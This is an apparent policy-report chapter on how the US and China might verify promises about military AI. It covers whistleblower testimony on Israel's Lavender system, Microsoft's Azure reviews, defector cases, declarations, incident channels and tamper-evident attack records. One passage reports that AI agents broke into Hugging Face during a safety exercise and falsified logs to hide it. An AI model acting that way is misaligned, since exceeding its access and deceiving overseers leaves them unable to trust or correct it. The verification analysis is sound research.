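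The Russian operation that OpenAI reported in October had more impact than any other the company had disrupted, but AI played only a small part in it. The operators set up a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently did not know whom they were working for, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. The operators said they also posed as an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles. After a Polish report on one such event, a Polish member of the European Parliament proposed banning entry to people who professed support for Bandera.

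The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, which is how OpenAI learned about much of the operation. Even those reports were unreliable, because the operators had also asked the model to find events they could falsely take credit for. KJZZ reported that AI-generated material was a minority of the work. If China had aimed the same operation at Americans, the United States would have had good evidence of covert propaganda but little evidence that China had broken a promise about AI.

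## Whistleblowers, defectors and leaked documents

When an army runs a private copy of a model, the developer has no logs of what the soldiers do with it, but the soldiers know. Officers read the model's output, engineers set the confidence score at which it flags a target, and commanders tell both groups how carefully to check the results. Any of them may later talk about what they saw or copy a document. Outsiders can get such evidence from five kinds of source.

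| Source | What the source can establish | How others can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower: an insider who reports wrongdoing to an authority or the press | What the insider did or saw at work | Confirm the person's job, then compare the account with records and colleagues |
| Defector: an insider who moves to a rival state and seeks its protection | How a whole programme worked, sometimes over many years | Question the person repeatedly, and look for sites and other witnesses that fit |
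| Anonymous press source: an insider whose name only the journalist knows | The same as a whistleblower, but readers cannot judge the source's access or motives | Look for several sources with separate knowledge, and for documents |
| Leaked file: an order, contract or message | What someone wrote, and when | Compare it with genuine files, and ask the people it names |
| Interviewed employee: someone who answers inspectors with the employer's knowledge | Answers to the inspectors' own questions | Interview colleagues separately and look for contradictions |

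Testimony and documents have different weaknesses. A genuine order proves what a commander wrote, but not whether anyone obeyed it. An officer can describe what people did, though the officer may exaggerate, misremember or have seen only a small part of the work.

### Gospel and Lavender

The fullest public account of how soldiers use AI comes from two investigations of Israel's war in Gaza by +972 Magazine and its Israeli sister publication Local Call. The first, *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023), describes Habsora, or "the Gospel", a system that proposes buildings to bomb. It draws on interviews with seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community, some of whom had taken part in operations in Gaza, as well as Palestinian testimony and official statements. The army openly acknowledges the system and, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find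 targets in Gaza* (2023), claims that it helps find targets quickly while reducing civilian casualties.

The second investigation, +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), concerned a system that marked people as potential targets. Its sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets. They said Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. The three best-known figures they gave are not equally well supported.

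| Claim | Who made it | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender marked about 37,000 people | Four of the six officers | This was a peak, and the number changed with the score required |
| An officer spent about 20 seconds on each target | One senior officer, "B." | He was describing his own work on suspected junior militants |
| About 10% of those marked were errors | Several officers, citing an internal check | The check covered a random sample of several hundred people |

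The 10% figure is the easiest to misuse. If the sample contained 300 people, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 13% because of sampling error alone. The rate also depended on the score at which Lavender marked someone. B. said that on days without enough targets, officers attacked people with lower scores. Those people resembled known militants less closely, so errors were probably more common among them than in the sample. The army also did not attack everyone Lavender marked, so multiplying 37,000 by 10% does not give the number of people it killed by mistake.

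This testimony is the right kind of evidence for checking a promise of human control, because it describes things no satellite could have recorded. Human control takes information, time and authority, and the officers described all three. They did not have to look at the raw intelligence behind a marking. B. used his 20 seconds to check that the target was a man, because the army assumed that any woman the system marked was a mistake. After the army approved the system for general use, about two weeks into the war, officers in effect had to treat its markings as orders.

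Even if the testimony were entirely true, it would not show a breach of the human-control promise, which covers only the launch of a major operation, because people decided to go to war in Gaza. To check the promise, a government would need equally detailed testimony from the headquarters where such decisions are made, and far fewer people work there.

The army rejected the account, telling the magazine that its AI systems were "auxiliary tools" and that an analyst had to examine every target independently. In a longer statement, which The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It said Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack.

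Part of this denial is hard to reconcile with a private lecture that an army officer gave the year before. Speaking at Tel Aviv University in 2023, the head of the AI centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a tool that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said the army had used it in 2021 and showed how it ranked the results. +972 Magazine obtained the footage and the slides. The officer also insisted that people made the final decisions, so the lecture is evidence that such a tool existed but doesn't support the 20-second claim.

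The two sides' accounts of the 20 seconds may not contradict each other, because the army cited its directives while the officers described what they did. A rule can require an independent examination, and an officer under pressure to produce targets can still approve one after listening briefly to a voice. Only the approval records could settle how long officers took, and the army has them. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concluded that outsiders could not fully judge the claims unless the army gave them access to its systems.

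The officers' accounts also differ from one another. One said that the army bombed junior militants on a large scale only in the first week or two of the war. But the approval to rely on Lavender came about two weeks in, and another officer said that the tracking lists did not include everyone it had marked until some weeks later. One officer said the army would accept killing up to 15 civilians alongside each junior target, and another said up to 20. Honest witnesses who worked in different places often disagree in this way, but an investigator trying to date a violation would not know which account to use.

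B. in particular seems credible because he defended the system, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and because he admitted his own part in the bombing. Someone inventing a scandal would have little reason to do either. But he is only one source, and later coverage added less support than its volume suggested. Fortune (2024) noted that the magazine had shared its sources' accounts with The Guardian, so the newspaper's story was not independent confirmation. Human Rights Watch (2024) made its own assessment and found that four of the army's digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. That finding concerns the quality of the tools, not how long an officer looked at each result.

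### What Microsoft's first review missed

Leaks about the same army's use of Microsoft's services had more effect because the company could compare them with its own records. Early in 2025, the Associated Press (AP) reported that the Israeli military used Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages, then checked them against its targeting systems. Internal Microsoft data linked several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200, according to an AP story on SecurityWeek.

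Microsoft (2025) reported in May that it and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees, reviewed documents, and found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own machines, or what the Israeli military did on other companies' clouds.

On 6 August The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft ousts its Israel chief*, the newspaper described a system that had taken in millions of calls a day since 2022. According to leaked Microsoft documents, the Israeli military had 11,500 terabytes of data on servers in the Netherlands, though it was unclear how much belonged to Unit 8200. Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September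 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had cut off a unit of Israel's defence ministry from certain storage and AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith wrote that investigators had found evidence for parts of The Guardian's story, including the storage in the Netherlands and the use of AI services.

Smith said that The Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access, because it had promised its customers not to read their data. This only partly explains the earlier failure, since the second investigation did not read the customer's data either. It found its evidence in Microsoft's own financial statements, emails and internal documents, the sort of material that the first review could also have searched. The second team probably succeeded because it had a precise allegation and so knew where to look.

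The first team may also have had unhelpful witnesses. The Decoder (2026), citing the Israeli newspaper Globes, wrote that Microsoft later examined whether its Israeli office had been open enough with headquarters about the defence ministry's use of its systems. The office's head left in May 2026. The Decoder also cited a Guardian report that the investigation considered whether Israeli employees felt divided between the company and the military. Inspectors who interview employees about their own country's armed forces should expect the same problem.

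Only part of The Guardian's story has been confirmed. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that officers had used the stored calls to prepare air strikes. Microsoft has not confirmed this, and its investigation could hardly have done so because investigators never opened the recordings. CTech reported in June 2026 that Covington's later work had not changed the investigation's factual findings. The evidence had probably been moved by then, since the data appeared to leave the Netherlands after The Guardian's first story. Intelligence sources cited in an extract published by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre said that Unit 8200 planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the newspaper's questions.

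### Claude in American operations

In early 2026, a Chinese analyst would have found similar but less detailed press reports about the United States. In February The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people, reported that American forces had used Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The forces reportedly had access to Claude through the defence software company Palantir. The newspaper later reported that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had used Claude during strikes on Iran.

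Anthropic would not say whether Claude was used in any particular operation. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, confirmed in February that the Pentagon used the model for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that his forces were using AI tools in the war with Iran and that people made the final decisions on what to strike.

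People in a position to know have therefore said on the record that the American military used Claude for planning and used AI of some kind against Iran. The claim that Claude played a part in the Maduro raid comes from unnamed sources, who did not say what the model did there. It might have summarised radio intercepts or helped choose the landing site. Nobody has described how long American officers looked at its suggestions or whether they could reject them, so Beijing can learn much less about human control from these reports than the world learned from the six Israeli officers who described Lavender.

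### Two defectors and a fabricator

Governments faced the problem of the lone insider long before AI. The Soviet Union had joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which did not provide for inspections. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, director of a research institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to France. He said his institute belonged to Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that concealed a huge weapons programme. Britain and the United States confronted the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and in January 1991 a joint team visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts obstructed the visits, but the team saw equipment that was hard to justify for medical research.

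Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head, had helped prepare the sites for those visitors. He moved to the United States in 1992 and gave a fuller account. That year Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme had existed. The case was strong because two senior men had left separately and spoken to different governments, and because inspectors had visited some of the places they described. Alibek's main story was confirmed, but specialists still dispute some of his later claims.

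The case of Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi engineer code-named "Curveball", shows how the same process can fail. He sought asylum in Germany in 1999 and said that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. German intelligence questioned him and passed the results to the Americans, who had almost no direct access to him. American military intelligence circulated nearly a hundred reports from him alone, and a reader could easily have mistaken the repetition for corroboration. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, used the claims at the UN to argue for war. Al-Janabi admitted in 2011 that he had made them up.

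Satellite pictures offered a way to check Curveball's story. They showed a wall that would have blocked the trucks at a site where he said they drove in and out, but analysts explained it away as a possible deception. UN inspectors found the wall when they visited days after Powell's speech, but the war began the next month. Both governments that heard Pasechnik also had to trust a stranger who wanted their protection. The difference was that they then tested his story and let the results affect their judgment.

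### Protected channels, asylum and rewards

Several proposals for AI agreements would rely on insiders. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) judges whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective, because they have strong precedents and can test many kinds of claim. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would use both to enforce a ban on certain AI research. Baker and colleagues consider both methods relatively simple and ready sooner than monitoring equipment inside data centres, but call their effectiveness unclear, because whistleblowing depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people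 can lie.

These proposals mainly concern building AI or running it at large scale, and Baker and colleagues limit theirs to activities that use thousands of advanced chips for months. Changing a headquarters' rules on who must approve an attack requires no extra chips. But an insider can report that change as easily as they can report a secret training run, so insider reporting carries over to promises about use better than any hardware-based method.

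The simplest version is a protected channel, in which both states pass laws allowing their officers and engineers to report one narrow matter, such as an operation that software launched without a person's decision, to a joint body that keeps the report secret. Baker and colleagues also favour narrow, non-public reporting. Governments could agree to this more easily because an officer could not use the channel to hand over war plans. The main weakness is that officers may not trust it. A Chinese officer would have to believe that the joint body's Chinese members would not give him away, and an American officer would worry about being prosecuted for disclosing classified information to a body with Chinese members.

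Asylum would protect a whistleblower better, and inspectors once had the power to help with it. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave the inspectors in Iraq the right to interview Iraqis in private, and to take them and their families abroad to do so. The chief inspector, Hans Blix, was reluctant to take people abroad and said that he was not running a defection agency. Many of the scientists asked for a witness or a tape recorder, presumably to protect themselves if their government accused them of saying too much. When they denied that Iraq had banned weapons, American officials took this as a sign of fear. After the invasion the Americans found no stockpiles of such weapons. The scientists' denials had been correct even though they were frightened, and the lies had come from a defector who was safe in Germany.

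A reward may persuade an honest officer to accept the danger of reporting, but it also attracts people who invent claims, as asylum attracted al-Janabi. Paying only after inspectors have confirmed a report would deter some of them. However, confirming that a state broke a promise about human control may require approval records that the state refuses to show, so an honest officer might never be paid.

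The accused state's more basic objection is that a rival's reward looks like an attempt to recruit spies. In May 2025 the CIA released videos in Mandarin that encouraged Chinese officials to contact it. If the United States then offered money and resettlement to officers who reported breaches of an AI agreement, Beijing could not easily tell the two programmes apart. It would also have good reason to treat them as the same, because an officer who came to report a violation would know other secrets, and American intelligence would certainly ask about them. Washington would object just as strongly to a Chinese fund for American drone operators who reported breaches. Rewards would be less provocative if both states funded them and the joint body awarded them, but the officer would still need a country willing to resettle him.

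### Why open societies leak more

A secret is much more likely to come out if many people know it. If 200 people know about a forbidden practice, and each independently has a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one of them talks that year is about 87%. If only five people know, it is about 5%. Many officers handled Lavender's results every day, which helps to explain why six of them eventually spoke to reporters. But it could be that only a handful of engineers and generals know about a setting that lets software launch an offensive on its own.

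The risk of punishment matters too. If each of the 200 had a 0.05% chance of talking, because the state watches them closely and there is no free press, the chance of a disclosure would fall to about 10%. The world would then be about nine times as likely to hear of a violation in the more open state as of the same violation in the closed one. In real closed states the chance per person may be even lower. By Alibek's account, the Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet it had run for more than fifteen years before Pasechnik left. Most of its employees knew only their own part of the work, which would also be true of a large military AI programme.

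American and Israeli insiders can speak out more easily than Chinese ones because they have newspapers, courts and sometimes sympathetic colleagues. Microsoft employees protested publicly against their company's Israeli contracts, which employees of a Chinese company supplying the PLA would not have been free to do. Some Chinese secrets still leak, such as the internal files of the hacking contractor i-Soon, which someone published in 2024. But a count of published scandals will make the United States look worse than China even if the two behave identically, and American officials who expect this have a reason to resist any agreement that relies mainly on leaks for evidence.

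## Declarations and incident channels

States can also deliberately provide evidence about themselves. A declaration is a state's statement of what it has, does or will not do. By itself it is weak evidence, because a state that breaks its commitment will usually make the same statement as one that keeps it. Suppose 95% of compliant states would declare that people control their weapons, and 90% of violators would too. An analyst who thought a violation 10% likely would still think it about 9.5% likely after hearing the declaration. A refusal to make it would be stronger evidence, raising the estimate to about 18%, though states also refuse for other reasons.

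A declaration helps verification later by giving a state's critics a statement to check against other evidence. The Israeli army has stated that an analyst must examine every target independently, so its approval records could one day prove that statement false. Specific declarations are easier to check. Almost no evidence could contradict "we keep humans in control", but if a state declared that a general approves every operation of more than a hundred strikes, a single order for such an operation with only a captain's signature would contradict it. The Shenzhen understanding offers very little to check, since only the American side has described it, in an interview.

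Confidence-building measures and notifications often accompany declarations. A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step that makes a state's conduct easier for rivals to understand but doesn't prove compliance, such as inviting foreign officers to watch an exercise. A notification is a message about a single event. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union had to give each other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile. Each side could check these notices by watching for the launch with its own satellites, but states would have no comparable way to check most notifications about AI.

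### What states have declared about military AI

The United States, Britain and France made an early declaration on AI and nuclear weapons in a paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised human control of every action critical to informing and executing a decision to use nuclear weapons. This promise is wider than the statement Biden and Xi made in Lima two years later, because the word "informing" would probably also rule out letting software alone judge that an attack was under way.

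In February 2023 the Netherlands hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a general "call to action". The United States also presented its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy there. The first draft repeated the nuclear promise, but the version that other states endorsed from November 2023 omitted it. More than 50 states have joined, though not China. Endorsing states agree to release "appropriate" information about how they carry out the declaration, but each decides for itself what is appropriate, and nobody reviews the result.

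At the second REAIM summit, in Seoul in September 2024, 60 of the 100 countries present adopted a "blueprint for action" that again included human control over nuclear weapons. China did not, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* (2024), and an American official had complained that summer that China refused to make such a promise. But Xi affirmed the same principle with Biden two months later. China may have disliked a text that American allies had drafted more than it disliked the principle, so its not adopting the blueprint was poor evidence of how it ran its nuclear forces. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, 35 of 85 countries endorsed the final text, but the United States and China did not.

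| Text | United States | China | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-power nuclear statement, 2022 | Joined | Not a party | None |
| REAIM, The Hague, 2023 | Joined | Joined | None |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Joined | Did not join | "Appropriate" information, with no set form or deadline |
| REAIM, Seoul, 2024 | Joined | Did not join | None |
| Biden–Xi nuclear statement, 2024 | Joined | Joined | None |
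| REAIM, Spain, 2026 | Did not join | Did not join | None |

None of these texts is legally binding. The longest-running effort to write binding rules is under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. On 21 November 2026, two days after the Shenzhen meeting, the convention's review conference in Geneva gave a group of government experts two years to prepare an instrument on autonomous weapons and to recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and 163 states had called for negotiations the month before. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the United States and Russia opposed binding rules, and delegates changed "negotiate" to "develop" in the mandate after some of them objected.

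The mandate creates no duty to report on autonomous weapons, because the instrument does not exist yet. The conference also failed to review how states were carrying out the convention's existing rules. A News reported that procedural disagreements had prevented the review.

A future instrument might also leave out much of what the human-control promise covers. The expert group's draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), provisionally describes an autonomous weapon as a system that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. That description excludes software that recommends targets to an officer, however little time the officer spends on each one. Some states also do not want the wording on control to change existing obligations. According to a United Nations transcript of the group's September 2026 session, Turkey said that references to control and human judgment set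 no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct human control of a weapon.

### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

On 20 September 2026, in New York, Bessent proposed to China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, that the United States and China warn each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the talks left out chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet replied.

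By the end of that week the two presidents had met in Washington, and each government had published its own account. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", whose next exchange would take place by November, and a bilateral channel for "SI incidents". Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, called the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and described its subject as the technology's risks and benefits.

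In a 10 November speech covered by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on what would trigger an alert, who would staff the channel or what either side should do after a message. It also noted that China's public summary mentioned neither testing nor human authority.

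The Shenzhen meeting did not visibly settle these questions. The Chinese account included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger for using the channel was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyber attack that shuts down a hospital. These thresholds would produce very different numbers of messages, because an agent that gained unauthorised access to a government website but did no damage would meet Triolo's threshold and not Chan's.

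Triolo also thought that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and that the channel would need dedicated technical staff. The talks in Geneva in May 2024 went badly partly because the Americans sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted to politics and trade, according to MacCarthy and Schonander (2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*).

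Even a well-staffed incident channel works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina.

### Accidents and deliberate use

Melanie Sisson of Brookings divided possible incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI, VOA reported. An incident channel suits accidents, because a government whose experiment has gone wrong usually wants the other side to know that it isn't under attack. A government that has ordered an attack wants to hide it, so a year without reports is consistent with full compliance or with any number of secret operations.

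An absence of incident reports may not show that there were no accidents. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. If a developer's records are false, the developer may not know that it has anything to report, and its government will know even less. The incident also shows that China has as much reason as the United States to want an incident channel, since the runaway agents were American.

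Investigators would learn more from a message than from silence. Suppose an American water company finds an AI agent in its network, and investigators trace it to China but think an accident and a deliberate intrusion equally likely. If China then uses the incident channel to say that the agent escaped from a laboratory test, it concedes that the intrusion happened, that AI ran it and that it came from China. Investigators normally struggle to prove each of these, and would now only have to establish whether the intrusion was deliberate.

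The investigators should judge the explanation largely by when it arrives. If China would send such a message after 80% of real accidents and, as a cover story, after 40% of deliberate intrusions that had come to light, the message would raise the probability of an accident from 50% to about 67%. A message that arrived before the company had noticed anything would be much better evidence, because an attacker has little reason to expose an operation that is still secret. If China would send an early message after 40% of accidents but only 2% of deliberate intrusions, the message would raise the probability from 50% to about 95%.

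The human-control promise is unusual because an accident can itself violate it. If software launched a large attack that no person had ordered, the state responsible would have broken its promise, but it would also have an urgent reason to say so, since others might otherwise conclude that it had chosen to start a war. A government that had deliberately struck first might tell the same story to delay retaliation. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that the two countries have no shared criteria for when to send a warning and no common understanding of how to respond to one, according to EconoTimes. He feared that one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A false report of an accident could also lead a state to treat a deliberate attack as a technical failure.

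### The record of self-reporting

In 1986, members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to report to each other every year on matters such as their high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. Fewer than half did so in most years before 2020, and only a little over half have done so since.

Participation is also a poor measure of honesty. The Soviet Union took part from the start while Biopreparat was secretly developing biological weapons. Its reports gave other governments no reason to suspect the programme, but they made the violation harder to explain away once Pasechnik had defected, because Britain and the United States could compare the Soviet government's statements with his account. Russia acknowledged past work on offensive weapons in its 1992 report.

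Weak oversight is common in arms control. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues) uses an Uppsala University database to sort 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by the checks they contained. Some agreements let an independent body confirm compliance, some only required states to report on themselves, and others only let members raise concerns. The largest group, nearly 40%, had no oversight. The study counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, expired in February 2026, which left American and Russian nuclear forces without a formal monitoring system.

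These figures are a rough guide, since the study came out of a two-day research event in April 2026 and its categories are loose. It lists SALT among the agreements with independent inspection, although SALT I provided for none. The 40% figure also counts a nineteenth-century agreement the same as a modern nuclear treaty. Still, a promise about military AI without any checks would not be unusual.

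### Are unverified promises worth having?

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, the political scientist Lonergan (2026) suggests judging the dialogue and channel as confidence-building measures, by whether they make the two rivals less opaque to each other and lower the risk that a crisis escalates by accident. On this view, the channel could succeed without ever detecting a violation. She argues against judging them as arms control because they have no verification or enforcement and would neither restrain AI innovation nor change the balance of power.

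MacCarthy and Schonander propose that each side adopt safeguards for its own reasons and tell the other about them, without bargaining. They see the 2024 nuclear statement as an example, because neither government's decision to keep people in control depended on the other's. In their view, the two sides negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

This argument is strong where a state would want to keep its promise even if it knew its rival was cheating, and nuclear launch is the clearest case. The argument is much weaker for other military decisions, where delegating to software can bring an advantage. It is weaker still for the promises about infrastructure and influence, because keeping them means giving up operations that may benefit a state whether or not its rival gives them up too.

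Breaking a promise can also damage a state's reputation. Wan and colleagues say the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which 111 states have joined but the United States, Russia and China have not, has made using these weapons more damaging to a state's reputation. They do not measure the effect, and both Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions. Concern for reputation can deter only violations that others are likely to discover, so it helps least where evidence is hardest to obtain.

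Sceptics reply that unverified promises reward the less scrupulous side. A government with active courts, a free press and a suspicious legislature may have to keep its word, while its rival cheats and still benefits from that restraint. Their best example is biological weapons, because the Soviet Union built up Biopreparat, its secret weapons programme, after signing the convention that banned them. But Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, three years before the treaty and without a Soviet promise in return, so the United States gave up few weapons because of the treaty itself.

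The American and Chinese governments also disagree about which of them is less scrupulous. An American sceptic would point to Chinese secrecy, while a Chinese sceptic could point to the Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command and to American opposition in Geneva to binding rules.

For now, the choice is mostly between an unverified promise and no promise, which weakens the sceptics' argument. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, wrote in September that dialogue with other countries "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". An administration that takes this view is unlikely to accept inspectors, and China has shown no sign of inviting them.

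The harm a false promise does depends on what the other side changes because of it. If water companies keep watching their networks as closely as before, a broken infrastructure promise leaves them no worse defended than if it had never been made. But if one army slows its decisions because the other has falsely promised to do the same, it could lose the opening hours of a war.

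## Secure records and inspections of human control

Inspectors cannot confirm a state's promise of human control by examining an armed drone's hardware alone, because the same drone can attack under an operator's remote control or on its own, depending on its software. Altmann notes in *Verification Is Possible* (2024) that armed forces would find an inspection of that software far too intrusive and could change the software afterwards. He quotes the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body set up by Congress, which called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable".

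A ban on all armed drones would be easier to check, because inspectors could look for bomb bays and weapon mounts. But about 40 countries already own such drones, and Altmann doesn't expect those countries to give them up soon. He and a fellow physicist, Mark Gubrud, have therefore proposed checking each attack afterwards for evidence that a person ordered it.

### A sealed record of each attack

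Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, designed their scheme for a future treaty under which a person would have to select every target and decide on every attack. The control station would record four things each time:

- the video and other data that the operator saw
- a second video of the operator's hands on the controls and of the screen
- the commands that the console received
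- codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander, perhaps held in physical keys without which the weapon would not work

The state would keep this record and give a treaty organisation only a cryptographic hash of it. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. In *AI Verification*, a report for CSET, Mittelsteadt (2021) ran the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis through a common hash function and got 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing a single bit of the file gives a different one. The file can't be reconstructed from the string. The state would therefore commit itself to one version of the record without showing it to anyone.

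A "glass box", so called because its design would be public, would store each hash with the time of the order to fire. A second glass box on the drone would detect the release of the weapon. In a hypothetical American strike on a Chinese military vehicle, the two boxes might work like this:

| Time | Event | What the equipment stores |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | The drone's camera picks up the vehicle, and software draws a box around it | The image as the operator saw it |
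| 14:02:41 | The operator selects the vehicle | The command and the video of the operator's hands |
| 14:02:58 | The commander approves, and the operator orders the drone to fire | Both identity codes; the console's glass box stores the hash and the time |
| 14:02:59 | The drone releases a missile | The drone's glass box stores the time and a hash of the drone's own data |
| 14:03:00 | The console's hash and time reach the drone | The drone's glass box stores them too |

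Inspectors would collect the hashes on periodic visits. Suppose that eight months later China alleges that the drone chose the vehicle itself. In the 2013 version, the treaty organisation could ask the United States for the original record if enough evidence supported the suspicion. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, suggested adding a quota of random checks. Altmann would also allow challenges, for example after a suspiciously fast reaction or after a swarm split into more groups than a plausible number of operators could control. He would delay disclosure until the record no longer mattered to the fighting, which would probably take months but not much more than a year.

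The inspector would then hash the American record and compare the result with the string collected earlier. She would check that the order came before the release, and that the drone's box held the console's hash, which would show that the drone and console had been in contact. She would watch the video only after these checks, to judge whether the people in it had made a decision.

The organisation's database would give a thief a little information, although Gubrud and Altmann describe it as useless to one. The times in it would show how many attacks each console had ordered, and when. Hashes protect short texts less well than videos. A rival who suspected that a record contained a one-line order could hash every likely wording until one matched. To prevent this, the state would have to add a long random number to the text before hashing it.

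### Attacks that leave no record

A matching hash proves that nobody has altered the record since the attack, but not that the record was genuine to begin with or that every attack has one. A state could keep some drones off the treaty's register and leave out their glass boxes. It could also have software at the control station issue the order while an operator sat with his hands on the controls. The scheme makes forgery harder because the state has to finalize its record within about a second of the order, but it could film the operator's hands in advance. Altmann acknowledges that researchers have yet to study cheating systematically.

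Even armies that kept their commitments would have gaps in their records. If jamming cut the link just after the order, the drone's box would not receive the console's hash, and the record would resemble that of a drone that had fired on its own. If the enemy shot the drone down, its box would be lost. For weapons that destroy themselves in the attack, Altmann proposes that the drone send its data to the control station beforehand, which also requires a working link. Jamming is also one of the main reasons for giving a drone the ability to choose targets, so the evidence would be weakest in the conditions that give states the most reason to break their commitments.

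Random checks would work well against frequent cheating. Suppose software decided 100 of an army's 10,000 attacks in a year, and an inspector could identify those attacks from their records. Opening 50 records at random would give the inspector about a 40% chance of finding at least one such attack, and opening 300 would give about a 95% chance. If software decided only one attack, opening 300 records would give a 3% chance of finding it. The human-control promise concerns rare, large operations, so an inspector would have to ask for the record of a particular operation.

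Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible compared with the cost of developing and maintaining the weapons, because armed forces already routinely record remote attacks. That is plausible for a drone that costs millions of dollars, but a tamper-proof box and regular inspections could cost more than a few-hundred-dollar drone.

### The officer who approves everything

Even complete and genuine records, including video, cannot show whether a commander was weighing the evidence for each attack or merely waiting for the next target. Suppose every hash matches, and the records show that a commander used her key to approve 180 machine recommendations in an hour. That is 20 seconds each, about the pace that one Israeli officer reported for Lavender, an Israeli AI targeting system.

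An inspector could learn more from how often a commander refuses the software's recommendations than from how quickly she decides. If one recommendation in 20 is wrong, a commander who catches every error has only about a one in 10,000 chance of finding nothing to refuse among 180. Approving all 180 would then be strong evidence that she wasn't checking. But if the software makes only one error in 1,000 recommendations, a careful commander would find nothing to refuse among 180 about 84% of the time. The inspector therefore needs to know the software's error rate, which the state may not want to disclose. The inspector could instead add false targets to an exercise and count how many the commander rejects, though a commander who expected the test would probably check more carefully than she would in a war.

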